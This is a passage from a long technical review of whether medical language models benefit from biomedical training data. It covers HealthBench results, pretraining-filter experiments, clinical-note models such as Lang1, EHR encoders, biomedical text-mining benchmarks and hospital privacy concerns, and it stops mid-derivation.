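KMed's HealthBench gains are smaller after correcting for reply length, because longer replies satisfy more criteria. Its direct replies averaged about 4,100 characters on HealthBench Hard. A standard correction, which subtracts points for every character beyond 2,000, reduces the gain on that test from 18.9 points to 6.8, and on HealthBench Professional from 12.3 to 8.9. After the correction, KMed no longer leads the direct-answer versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard.

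The direct version's score for taking account of context, such as noticing that a patient hasn't mentioned something important, rose from 9 to 36. Its score for completeness rose from 21 to 46 and for accuracy only from 35 to 44, while its score for writing quality fell slightly. Missing context was also a problem in Bean and colleagues' trial, and these results suggest that fine-tuning can address it.

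Gemma 4 simulated the training conversations by playing both the user and the assistant, working from cases based on the objectives of Korea's clinical skills exam. Kimi K3, a Chinese general-purpose model, wrote the answers for the first stage and the criteria for the second. So KMed did need fine-tuning on biomedical examples (sense 3), but general-purpose models already had the medical knowledge to write most of them. The developers supplied a description of how a good clinician behaves. The same method raised the HealthBench Hard score of Qwen3.8 27B from 35.6 to 50.1, so it doesn't depend on one base model.

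### Size, task and kind of training

Small models have the most to gain from extra biomedical text because they retain less medical knowledge from their general training. They are also the easiest to damage, as happened with OpenBioLLM 8B and the language-mixing Mistral 7B. In exact pairs at 70 billion parameters, models with and without added biomedical training mostly perform about the same. The effects of model size and age are hard to separate because developers were improving general training data at the same time, and Llama 3 left less room for improvement from medical training than Llama 2 did.

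The effect of biomedical training depends on the task more than most of these studies allow for. Training on published articles helped a little with exam questions, mainly after further fine-tuning, and hardly at all with clinical notes. This fits the difference in style between articles and notes. The results don't show whether training on the notes themselves helps, which Lehman and colleagues and the developers of Lang1 have studied. The 2024 studies did not test open-ended conversation, where KMed improved most.

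Continued pretraining has produced small gains in knowledge but made models worse at following instructions, which developers then have to repair. Fine-tuning with a reward teaches a model to use what it knows. The largest gains in this section came from fine-tuning with a reward or from Google's work on its own model. There are too few careful experiments to be sure that the kind of training makes the difference, rather than the skill and budget of the people doing it.

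These experiments don't cover the largest closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameters of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so outsiders can't add medical training to them and retest them. The largest models in the exact pairs have 70 billion parameters. A closed medical model called Cura 1T has about a trillion, but its developers used feedback from HealthBench and MedXpertQA to refine its training, so its high scores on those tests don't show how much medical training would help elsewhere. The gains shrank between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and it is a reasonable guess that the same trend holds for models many times larger. Outsiders also lack a clean baseline, because the companies may already have fine-tuned their general-purpose models on medical conversations and released only the resulting versions.

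## Experiments that take biology out of the training data

Further training a finished general-purpose model on biomedical text usually changes its exam scores by a few points. The value of the biomedical text in its original training data, *S*(*T*) − *S*(*T* \ *B*), is harder to measure, because researchers have to train the model from scratch twice, with and without that text. Several groups have done something close to this since 2025. Most wanted to build models that lack dangerous knowledge, and some chose medicine as a harmless subject for testing their methods.

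### How much biomedical text is in a general collection

The Pile, the public collection behind GPT-Neo, is the best-documented case. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists its 22 parts. Full articles from PubMed Central make up 14.40% of the text that a model reads, a share second only to that of ordinary web pages. PubMed abstracts make up 3.07%, and summaries of US government health research grants 0.30%. The two PubMed parts are an eighth of the collection by size but 17.47% of what the model reads, because it goes through them twice for every pass over the web pages. Gao, Biderman and colleagues gave extra weight to sources they considered high in quality, and they included PubMed Central because they hoped it would help with medical uses.

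A general-purpose model that trains on the whole Pile gets PubMed abstracts from 30 million publications, plus full articles, while BioGPT, a specialized model, trained on 15 million abstracts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a classifier over FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. It labeled 18% of the documents as medical, and only about 23% contained no medical tokens. In the German study of continued pretraining, a classifier labeled under 2% of ordinary web pages as medical. The two classifiers used different definitions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers who select pages for educational quality also get more medical text.

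The companies behind the leading models publish much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how, or how much. Companies may also fail to exclude data they say they exclude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, which reported that a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The biomedical share of the training data for a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 could be higher than the Pile's because of better sources, or lower because of safety filters.

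### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

Training data can include plenty of biomedical text and still contain very little about a particular disease. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much this scarcity matters, using general trivia rather than medical questions. For each question, a program identified the main person, place or thing in the question and in the answer, then counted the pretraining documents that mention both. For a question about the city where Dante was born, it counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

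The count of relevant documents is crude. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose clearly with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the count was around ten and more than 55% when it was ten thousand, or roughly ten points more for every tenfold increase.

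People given the background text did best on the questions about obscure facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also tested the link between relevant documents and accuracy by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web pages. They then trained a second one after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did about equally badly on questions with few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, so some of the drop may come from less training.

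If medical facts behave like trivia, a general-purpose model should do well on asthma or type 2 diabetes, which many documents discuss, and poorly on a disease known from a few dozen case reports. This remains a prediction, because Kandpal and colleagues used no medical questions. Licensing exams tend to ask about well-documented conditions, so a high score on one is weak evidence of how well a model knows rare diseases.

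The same slope suggests when extra biomedical pretraining should help. If accuracy rises by ten points per tenfold increase, then multiplying the number of relevant documents by *k* adds about

$$10\,\log_{10} k \ \text{points}$$

Doubling the number of documents adds about three points, consistent with the small gains from continued pretraining. Gains would be larger only for a disease that the general collection hardly mentions and the added text covers well. Another general collection probably wouldn't provide that coverage, because facts that were rare in one of the study's five collections were usually rare in the others (rank correlations between their document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97).

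Making a model bigger helps, but on these estimates not nearly enough. The researchers extrapolated from BLOOM to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and the paper gives both a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters as the answer. This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic for current models, because developers have since improved them in many ways besides size. Retrieval worked better. When the prompt included three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a standard search program, models from the GPT-Neo family improved at every level of rarity, and most on the rare facts. For rare diseases, supplying documents at the time of use (sense 4 of "need") may help more than extra pretraining.

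### Filters aimed at dangerous knowledge

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out to train a model that knew less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each pretraining document for harmfulness and removed every document above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and one on the original, with the same number of documents for each.

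On multiple-choice questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Scores did not drop significantly on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, other exam subjects, code or prose. However, a model that starts at 33.7% has very little knowledge of the subject to remove. Chen and colleagues also don't report what share of the data they removed.

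O'Brien and colleagues do report it, and their filter had a larger effect. They trained models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, so the data was the only planned difference. The first stage used 500 billion tokens from general web pages, and the second used 50 billion from a richer mix with more academic text and worked questions. Their simplest filter removed any document that contained two or more entries from a list of 6,178 technical terms. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the second stage to a classifier, which put about half of them back.

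| | Unfiltered | Term list in both stages | Term list, with classifier in second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, second stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Targeted biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Targeted biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

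The researchers also tested the models with the options hidden, measuring the probability a model gave each answer on its own and counting the most probable as its choice. The filtered models then scored at or close to chance. With the options shown, they scored about ten points above chance, probably because multiple-choice questions give clues to the answer. In the original set of targeted questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues evidently remained.

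They also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less familiar with exam questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter further on general multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points on the targeted questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering did little damage to other subjects. General scores moved by a point or two in either direction, except on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the model trained with the milder filter gained seven points. O'Brien and colleagues also tested school and college biology, which they wanted the models to retain, but show those results only in a chart. The small losses are somewhat surprising, because the term list was broad. It included ordinary medical terms such as "hematopoiesis" (the making of blood cells) and "microcephaly". On a labeled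 test set, the list caught 98% of the targeted documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch.

### Training a model without medicine

Rathi and Radford came much closer to measuring *S*(*T*) − *S*(*T* \ *B*) for medical exams, because they removed medicine itself from the training data. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When they first tried ordinary web text, even the largest models did poorly on medical tests. This is some evidence for sense 1, since FineWeb-Edu contains more biomedical text, though it may also be better written.

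The experiments compared two ways of removing medical text from the training data. Document filtering deleted the 18% of documents that a classifier labeled medical. Only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so this also deleted a lot of other text, and it missed medical sentences in the remaining documents. Token filtering targeted the medical tokens within each document. In one version, the model read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never read them.

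The researchers first trained the largest models on general multiple-choice questions so that the models could handle the format. The models trained without medical data then scored at about chance on MedQA and on a set of Indian medical entrance questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not change scores in other sciences or the humanities.

Their written answers were even worse. Models trained with token filtering answered common health questions from the public correctly at least ten times less often. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with document filtering answered as if "cold" referred to temperature, saying that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F and Covid when it is below 70°F.

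One might hope that a large enough model would make up for missing medical text with general ability. To see whether size helped, Rathi and Radford compared computing budgets. If a filtered model used an amount of computing *C*<sub>filtered</sub>, they estimated the smaller amount *C*<sub>unfiltered</sub> at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

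At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for the placeholder version of token filtering. The slowdown grew with model size within this range, but the researchers warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

### From small models and single subjects to medicine

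Small models do need biomedical training data in sense 1, since removing medical text reduced their MedQA scores to chance. If the same held for a model that scores 99%, the biomedical text in its general training data would account for about 74 of those points, while extra biomedical data adds a few at most.

That figure is best treated as an upper limit. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the topics on the exams they later used, so their filter targeted the exam material. Their exam results also come from only one model size, because smaller models scored too low, even without filtering, to show any effect. A much larger model with no medical training might still score above 25% by reasoning from general biology and chemistry, or by exploiting clues in the answer options, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seem to have done. *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as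 the subject to suppress, cautions that trends in its models of up to about a billion parameters may not extend to larger models or other subjects.

The experiments on dangerous knowledge are a weaker guide to medicine. They removed a narrow topic and left physiology, pharmacology and most of ordinary biology in place, so a model could still reason its way to some answers. Medicine is harder to separate from other subjects. Three quarters of the educational web pages contained at least some medical tokens, and Rathi and Radford had to decide case by case what counted as medical. They kept psychiatry, public health and pregnancy in the training data, although doctors need all three. The narrow filters do support the more limited claim that a model learns a subject's facts mainly from text about that subject. Their side effects were also small, which suggests that a developer can filter out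 dangerous biology without much harm to a model's general exam scores, though neither study reports separate results for clinical medicine.

These experiments don't show how much biomedical text a model needs, or which kind. They compare a full supply with almost none, and a general-purpose model might pass a licensing exam with a tenth of the medical text it is now trained on. The unfiltered models in Rathi and Radford's study learned medicine from educational web pages, so research articles may not be essential for exam questions. Researchers could test this by training one model with health websites but not PubMed, and another with the reverse, then giving both the same exam.

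## Tests on patient records and biomedical text processing

General training data contains enough medical writing for a model to learn the material on licensing exams, but very few patient records. Hospitals want software that can find follow-up instructions in those records or predict which patients will be readmitted. The strongest evidence for specialized training comes from models trained on hospitals' own notes.

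### What clinical notes look like

Doctors and nurses write notes quickly, for colleagues who already know the context. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* quotes a radiology report with the phrase "no evidence of evidence of fracture". Notes also contain unexplained abbreviations, which can be ambiguous. "CTA" can mean a scan of the blood vessels, but in a lung examination it means "clear to auscultation" (the lungs sound normal). A textbook would define the term, and a published case report would describe the whole episode from beginning to end.

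Patient notes are private, so few reach the web, and outside researchers mostly rely on MIMIC, a set of records from one Boston hospital. To use it, they must take a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement. The two editions that Lehman and colleagues used contain about 1.2 billion words of notes. New York University's hospitals have about 60 billion words of notes, but outsiders can't train on them.

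### Small models trained on notes in 2023

Lehman and colleagues tested 12 models, with 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks that use MIMIC notes:

- MedNLI pairs a sentence from a note with a statement by a doctor. The model must decide whether the note implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither.
- RadQA asks a doctor's question about a radiology report, and the model must pick out the words that answer it.
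- CLIP asks which sentences in a discharge summary call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a lab test.

They scored MedNLI by accuracy and the other two by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answers that the model found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers fine-tuned ten of the models on labeled examples of each task. They gave the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5-XXL, only a prompt with worked examples. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

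| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 770 million | Web | 84.9% | 70.0% | 77.9% |
| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Notes | 87.2% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | Web | 86.9% | 72.9% | 78.0% |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 85.2% | 68.4% | 79.3% |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | PubMed and notes | 90.0% | 75.9% | 80.5% |
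| GatorTron (small version) | 345 million | Mostly notes | 88.3% | 75.9% | 79.1% |
| BioMedLM | 2.7 billion | PubMed | 87.0% | 69.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 80.5% | 61.9% | 15.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between T5-Large and Clinical-T5-Large, which have the same architecture and size. Pretraining on clinical notes instead of web text added between two and five points on each task, enough to match or slightly beat a general-purpose model almost four times as large. RoBERTa has the same basic architecture as BioClinRoBERTa and GatorTron and used slightly more computing in pretraining, yet it scored lower on MedNLI and RadQA, probably because of the text it was pretrained on.

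The best model, BioClinRoBERTa, got about 97% of its pretraining tokens from PubMed and only 3% from the clinical notes in MIMIC. But BioMedLM, which trained on PubMed alone, did poorly on RadQA even though it is eight times as large as BioClinRoBERTa. BioMedLM beat GatorTron by ten points on licensing-exam questions, so knowing medicine and reading notes are partly separate skills.

GPT-3's score on CLIP understates its ability because CLIP's annotators followed a convention that a model can hardly guess from a prompt. They marked a bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" as follow-up if the next sentence was marked as follow-up. On RadQA, the two prompted models beat the small clinical models when the clinical models had only 49 labeled questions to learn from, but the clinical models did better when they had more.

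These results are dated. GPT-3 is many generations old, and Lehman and colleagues did not fine-tune any models already trained to follow instructions. Their comparison of pretraining texts is less dated than their comparison with prompting, because it doesn't depend on how good the best commercial model was in 2023.

### When a small model repays its training

Lehman and colleagues also calculate how much text a hospital must process before pretraining and running a small clinical model takes less computation than running a larger general-purpose model that is already pretrained. They count about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model processes in use, and about six for each token in training, because training also has to compute how to adjust each parameter.

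Let *P<sub>c</sub>* and *P<sub>g</sub>* be the parameters of the clinical and the general model, *T*<sub>pre</sub> the tokens used to pretrain the clinical model, and *T* the tokens of notes that the hospital then processes. Leaving out fine-tuning, the two costs are equal when

$$6P_cT_{\text{pre}}+2P_cT=2wP_gT \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{3P_cT_{\text{pre}}}{wP_g-P_c}$$

The weight *w* is 1.12, because a general-purpose model's token list breaks notes into about 12% more pieces than a list made from notes. Clinical-T5-Large has 0.77 billion parameters and pretrained on 38 billion tokens, and T5-XL has 3 billion parameters. So

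$$T=\frac{3\times0.77\times38}{1.12\times3-0.77}\approx 34 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The researchers' own figure is about 40 billion tokens, which matches *w* = 1. They estimate that the University of Florida's health system writes 15 billion tokens of notes a year. A single task that reads every note once would offset the training in about two and a half years, and five such tasks would do so in about six months.

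The result depends on the general-purpose model having to be larger. If one with 0.77 billion parameters did equally well, the clinical model would save only the 12% in tokens, and the break-even point would move to 950 billion tokens, or more than sixty years of Florida's notes. The formula also leaves out staff time, cleaning the notes, and retraining when doctors change how they write. Hospitals should therefore first find the smallest general-purpose model that does the job.

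### Lang1 and five hospital forecasts

Jiang and colleagues used far more notes. They pretrained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens from 180 million notes, covering 11.7 million patients of New York University's hospitals, and on 627 billion tokens of web text. Half of the training tokens came from each source. The one-billion-parameter version stopped after 314.5 billion tokens, so it must have gone through the notes about twice and only a quarter of the web text.

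They also built a test, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. It has five tasks:

- whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge
- whether a newly admitted patient will die during the stay
- how long the stay will last, in four ranges
- whether the insurer will at first refuse the claim
- how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is, on a standard score that hospitals can't compute when they lack the patient's history

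Each task is a multiple-choice question placed after the note, and the model's forecast is the probability it assigns to each option letter. The test notes are from 2024, later than all of the training data, as they would be in hospital use.

The measure is AUROC. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, it is the chance that the model gives a higher risk *s* to a random patient who did return than to a random one who didn't, with ties counting half:

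$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{yes}}>s_{\text{no}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{yes}}=s_{\text{no}})$$

The scores below are averages over the five tasks, from the revised version of the study that Jiang and colleagues released in March 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning on labeled notes | Average AUROC | Range over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | All parameters | 85.2% | 76.7–95.9% |
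| Llama 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 70 billion | LoRA only | 80.5% | 70.4–91.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | All parameters | 72.4% | 64.4–78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | None | 72.5% | 60.4–94.2% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | None | 59.5% | 49.4–69.8% |

Without fine-tuning, none of the 14 models did well on any task except predicting death in the hospital, where DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.2%, within two points of Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models already learn the signs of approaching death from web text, because those signs resemble what published case reports describe. Lang1's lead over the best unadapted model was largest, at almost 24 points, in predicting insurers' refusals, which depend on billing rules and on how a hospital documents its care.

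GPT-4o's score is probably too low. OpenAI's service did not provide the probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If GPT-4o answers "no" ten times for most patients, most comparisons are ties, which pull AUROC toward 50%. To save money, the researchers also used only 1,000 notes for most tasks. Fewer than 2% of the patients in the test died, so GPT-4o's mortality score depends on about 18 deaths.

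Fine-tuning on known outcomes mattered most. During pretraining, Lang1 got steadily better at reading-comprehension questions, but its forecasts stayed near chance until it trained on labeled notes. A version with no pretraining, fine-tuned on 362,259 labeled discharge notes, came within about 5 points of the pretrained model's score of about 76% on readmission. That is roughly how well the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did on its better tasks other than mortality. These results strongly support sense 3 of "need", fine-tuning on biomedical examples, for this kind of work.

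Pretraining on notes (sense 2) helped much more when labels were scarce than when they were plentiful. The most useful control is a version of Llama 3.2 1B with continued pretraining on published biomedical text. Lang1 beat it at every number of labeled examples, by 17.9 points with 100. Similarly, Jeong and colleagues found that medical models trained mostly on articles and exam questions had almost no advantage on clinical notes after fine-tuning. A developer building a model for hospital notes therefore needs to pretrain it on notes.

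The 70-billion-parameter model is harder to compare with Lang1 because its performance with full fine-tuning is unknown. With LoRA, a lighter method, it came within five points of Lang1 on average. If *w* is 1 and both models are already fine-tuned, the formula puts Lang1's break-even point against that model at about 14 billion tokens (3 × 1 × 314.5 / 69), which is less than a year of notes at a system like Florida's.

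Every fine-tuned model received only the first 512 tokens of a note, perhaps 400 words, while discharge notes in the set average about 1,000 words. Giving unadapted models the full text did not significantly change their scores. The study doesn't report fine-tuning on full notes, which might help the larger model more, since it can handle longer text.

The seven-billion-parameter version of Lang1 was only marginally better than the one-billion version. On average, Lang1 was also only slightly ahead of NYUTron, a 109-million-parameter model that the same hospital system had described in 2023 in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. NYUTron had beaten conventional statistical models by 5 to 15 points. Lang1 is more convenient, because one version fine-tuned on all five tasks scores only 0.4 points lower than five separate ones. Llama 3.2 1B loses 10.4 points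 in the same test.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Lang1's skills carry over to another health system, using MIMIC notes from intensive care patients in Boston. They fine-tuned one copy on MIMIC's labels and another on New York's. On three tasks (readmission, death and length of stay), the copy tuned on New York's labels scored within two points of the one tuned on MIMIC's. Lang1 also beat Llama 3.2 1B by 0.6 to 9.6 points. Like the New York notes, the Boston notes are in English and come from a large American teaching hospital, so this is a mild test of transfer.

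None of the general-purpose models in the study is newer than early 2025. The same New York group found that general-purpose models outperformed clinical AI products on other medical tests, so its preference for specialized training applies only to forecasts of this kind.

*ReMedi* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for newer prompted models, using MIMIC records in which half of the patients returned within 15 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason before answering, predicted a return for nearly everyone and so got 50.3% right. Google's medical model MedGemma did the same and got 50.1%. After the researchers fine-tuned a small medical model on reasoning that led to correct answers, its accuracy reached 90.5%, a gain that looks implausibly large.

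That fine-tuned model identified 100% of the patients who did not return, which should not be possible in a real forecast of readmission. Lang1, with hundreds of thousands of examples, falls far short of that figure. The way the researchers selected or processed the 10,000 cases may have revealed the outcomes to the model. The failure of the prompted models is easier to believe, but the study can't separate the effect of medical pretraining from that of fine-tuning, because Cao and colleagues used only a medical model as their base.

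### A general model on Stanford's coded records

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* that a general-purpose model could nearly match a specialized one on hospital data. They used EHRSHOT, a public test built from the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. Its 15 tasks include predicting long hospital stays, abnormal lab results, new diagnoses and findings on chest X-rays. The specialized model, CLMBR-T-Base, has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, represented as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

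The general-purpose competitor, GTE-Qwen2-7B, is an embedding model, like the one that Medprompt uses to match questions. The researchers first replaced each code with its name in plain English and arranged every patient's record as a short document, with recent lab values near the top (for example, "Hemoglobin (g/dL): 8.2 (low)"). The model turned the document into a list of numbers *z*. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then learned a weight for each number from labeled cases:

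$$P(\text{outcome})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot z)}}$$

Only the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from hospital data, and the language model doesn't change. A third method used no language model and fed counts of how often each code appeared to a standard prediction program.

| AUROC | General-purpose embedding | Stanford's model | Counting codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, readmission, intensive care | 77.1% | 82.4% | 77.4% |
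| Lab results | 86.5% | 83.2% | 72.8% |
| New diagnoses | 71.6% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 66.6% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Average | 75.5% | 76.9% | 71.9% |
| UK Biobank average | 73.6% | 70.9% | 69.0% |

Most of the disagreement with Lang1 doesn't show in the averages. On long stays, readmission and transfers to intensive care, the tasks closest to ReMedE's, Stanford's model led by more than five points, and the general-purpose model did no better than counting codes. The general-purpose model was clearly ahead only on lab results. That lead depended on the recent values in the document, since the model's score fell from 86.5% to 71.4% when the researchers removed the summary of measurements. Someone with medical knowledge had chosen the 24 measurements in that summary and marked each value as low, normal or high, so the summary is biomedical material at the time of use (sense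 4).

The form of the data probably explains some of the rest. EHRSHOT's records use standard codes, and once a code is translated into words such as "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", a general-purpose model can use what it learned about anemia from published text. Lang1's notes contain shorthand that web text lacks. The specialized models also differ. Lang1 was trained on 80 billion tokens of notes and has about seven times as many parameters as Stanford's model.

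Medical codes also transfer poorly between health systems. On the UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers, the general-purpose model overtook Stanford's on average. Hegselmann and colleagues had carefully mapped the British codes to Stanford's, but many had no equivalent in the vocabulary of Stanford's model. A hospital without its own model may therefore do better with a general-purpose one than with another institution's specialized model. Combining the two models on the Stanford data raised the average to 78.6%, so each seems to capture information that the other doesn't.

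### Finding names and relations in research articles

Biomedical researchers also use language models to extract facts from papers. PubMed adds about 5,000 articles a day, and databases of genes, drugs and diseases depend on programs that find every mention of a disease (named entity recognition) or identify how a chemical acts on a protein (relation extraction). General-purpose models have trained on many such papers, so unfamiliar text is not the problem here.

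*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama with older fine-tuned models on 12 tests. The older models beat the prompted models on ten of them, usually by a wide margin. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the work with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The GPT-4 column below gives its best result with zero, one or five examples in the prompt.

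| Test | Older fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical names (F1) | 95.0% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| Disease names (F1) | 90.9% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Drug interactions (F1) | 79.2% | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| MedQA (accuracy) | 42.0% | 76.5% | 95.6% |

Prompting works poorly for finding disease names because the scoring depends on the annotators' conventions. In a test set with 960 mentions, a fine-tuned BioBERT found 863 and added 111 wrong ones, for a precision of 89%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of about 89%. The GPT models found at most 512. A mention counts only if its first and last words match the annotators' choice, so if they marked "hereditary breast cancer" and the model returned "breast cancer", that is an error even if the model interpreted the sentence correctly. A model can learn such conventions from hundreds of labeled examples, but a few examples in a prompt don't cover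 them.

Exam questions were the exception because they require facts and reasoning, which large general-purpose models have plenty of, and the answer is a single letter. The older model tested on MedQA was a small BERT-type model with too little medical knowledge, and handling word boundaries more carefully would not have helped it.

GPT-5's near-tie on drug interactions needs checking. GPT-4o scored 78.7% on the same test, more than double GPT-4's score, while gains on names were modest. Most pairs of drugs in this dataset do not interact, so a small difference in how the two teams averaged over interaction types could explain much of the increase.

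Another comparison in the repeat study appears to contain a copying error. Hou and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored far below GPT-4 at rewriting scientific abstracts for lay readers, with 0.221 against 0.486 on a measure of word overlap with a human version. But in the original study, GPT-4 scored about 0.241 on that test, and 0.486 was its average over all 12 tests. The two models probably did about equally well on this test.

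Word overlap is a poor guide to the quality of summaries. GPT-4's word-overlap score for summarizing articles was barely more than half that of an older fine-tuned model. But when two health professionals rated 50 summaries on a five-point scale, they gave GPT-4 a higher score for readability (4.73 against 4.05) and the two models about the same score for accuracy, though they found GPT-4's summaries less complete.

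The older models had both biomedical pretraining and fine-tuning, so their lead doesn't show which one mattered. Chen and colleagues partly separated the two by fine-tuning both Llama 2 13B and PMC-LLaMA, a Llama model with continued pretraining on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. Llama 2 did better than PMC-LLaMA on at least ten of the 12 tests. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's F1 on disease names to 86.8%, close to the specialist models' 90.9%. For extracting facts from papers, labeled examples (sense 3) matter much more than extra biomedical pretraining (sense 2).

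GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, so the gap on names may have narrowed further. But part of it can't close, because some of the official answers are doubtful. Medical experts who reviewed GPT-5's supposed errors on question-answering tests found that some official answers were outdated or too coarse, and that GPT-5 had sometimes given the better diagnosis.

### Privacy and hospital-run models

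A hospital may not be free to use a commercial model even if it would give better results. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, restricts who may receive identifiable records, and research datasets add their own terms. When researchers first tested GPT-3 on clinical text in 2022, they could run only a few tasks because OpenAI kept users' inputs as training data, which MIMIC's agreement forbids. From January 2023, Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through a service certified under HIPAA. Cao and colleagues used Gemini through a Google service that MIMIC's provider approves, and did all their own training on local machines.

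Contracts of this kind have weakened the argument that privacy rules out large commercial models. Jiang and colleagues reply that removing names and dates may not be enough, since a language model might identify a patient from the rest of the note. They also want to be able to update a model as the hospital's patients and paperwork change.

These are reasons to run a model inside the hospital, and they favor small models, because few hospitals own the hardware for one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues think emergency departments will need models that work offline on a single hospital-grade GPU, or even on ordinary processors, and answer within half a second. Hospitals can also download small general-purpose models, so privacy supports biomedical training only indirectly, because it leads hospitals to use models of the sizes that gain the most from such training.

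Because a model trained on patient notes might reveal private information, Lehman and colleagues require users of their MIMIC models to complete the same training and sign the same kind of agreement as users of the MIMIC data. They suspect that this risk is why the University of Florida had not released the multi-billion-parameter versions of GatorTron. If hospitals can't share such models, each one must pay for its own, and smaller hospitals have fewer notes to train on.

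A model trained on notes also goes out of date. Both Lang1 and NYUTron lost accuracy as the time between their training data and the test notes grew, so a hospital that builds its own model should budget for retraining it.

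## Blinded comparisons of general models with clinical AI products

Few hospitals will train a model on their own notes, and a doctor who wants AI help with a clinical question is more likely to open a ready-made product. More than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, and OpenEvidence estimates that 40% use its product. In the summer of 2026, three research groups compared such products with general-purpose models. The clinical products came out ahead in two of the studies and the general-purpose models in the third.

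None of the three comparisons tested the effect of biomedical training data directly. OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and their competitors differ from a general-purpose model in the language model they run on, the documents they search, the hidden instructions that shape their answers and the interface doctors see. A win or loss reflects all of these differences at once, and the makers disclose little about any of them, least of all about training.

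### How retrieval differs from training

Training and retrieval both bring medical text to a model, but at different times. Write *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *q*) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer *a* to question *q*. Then

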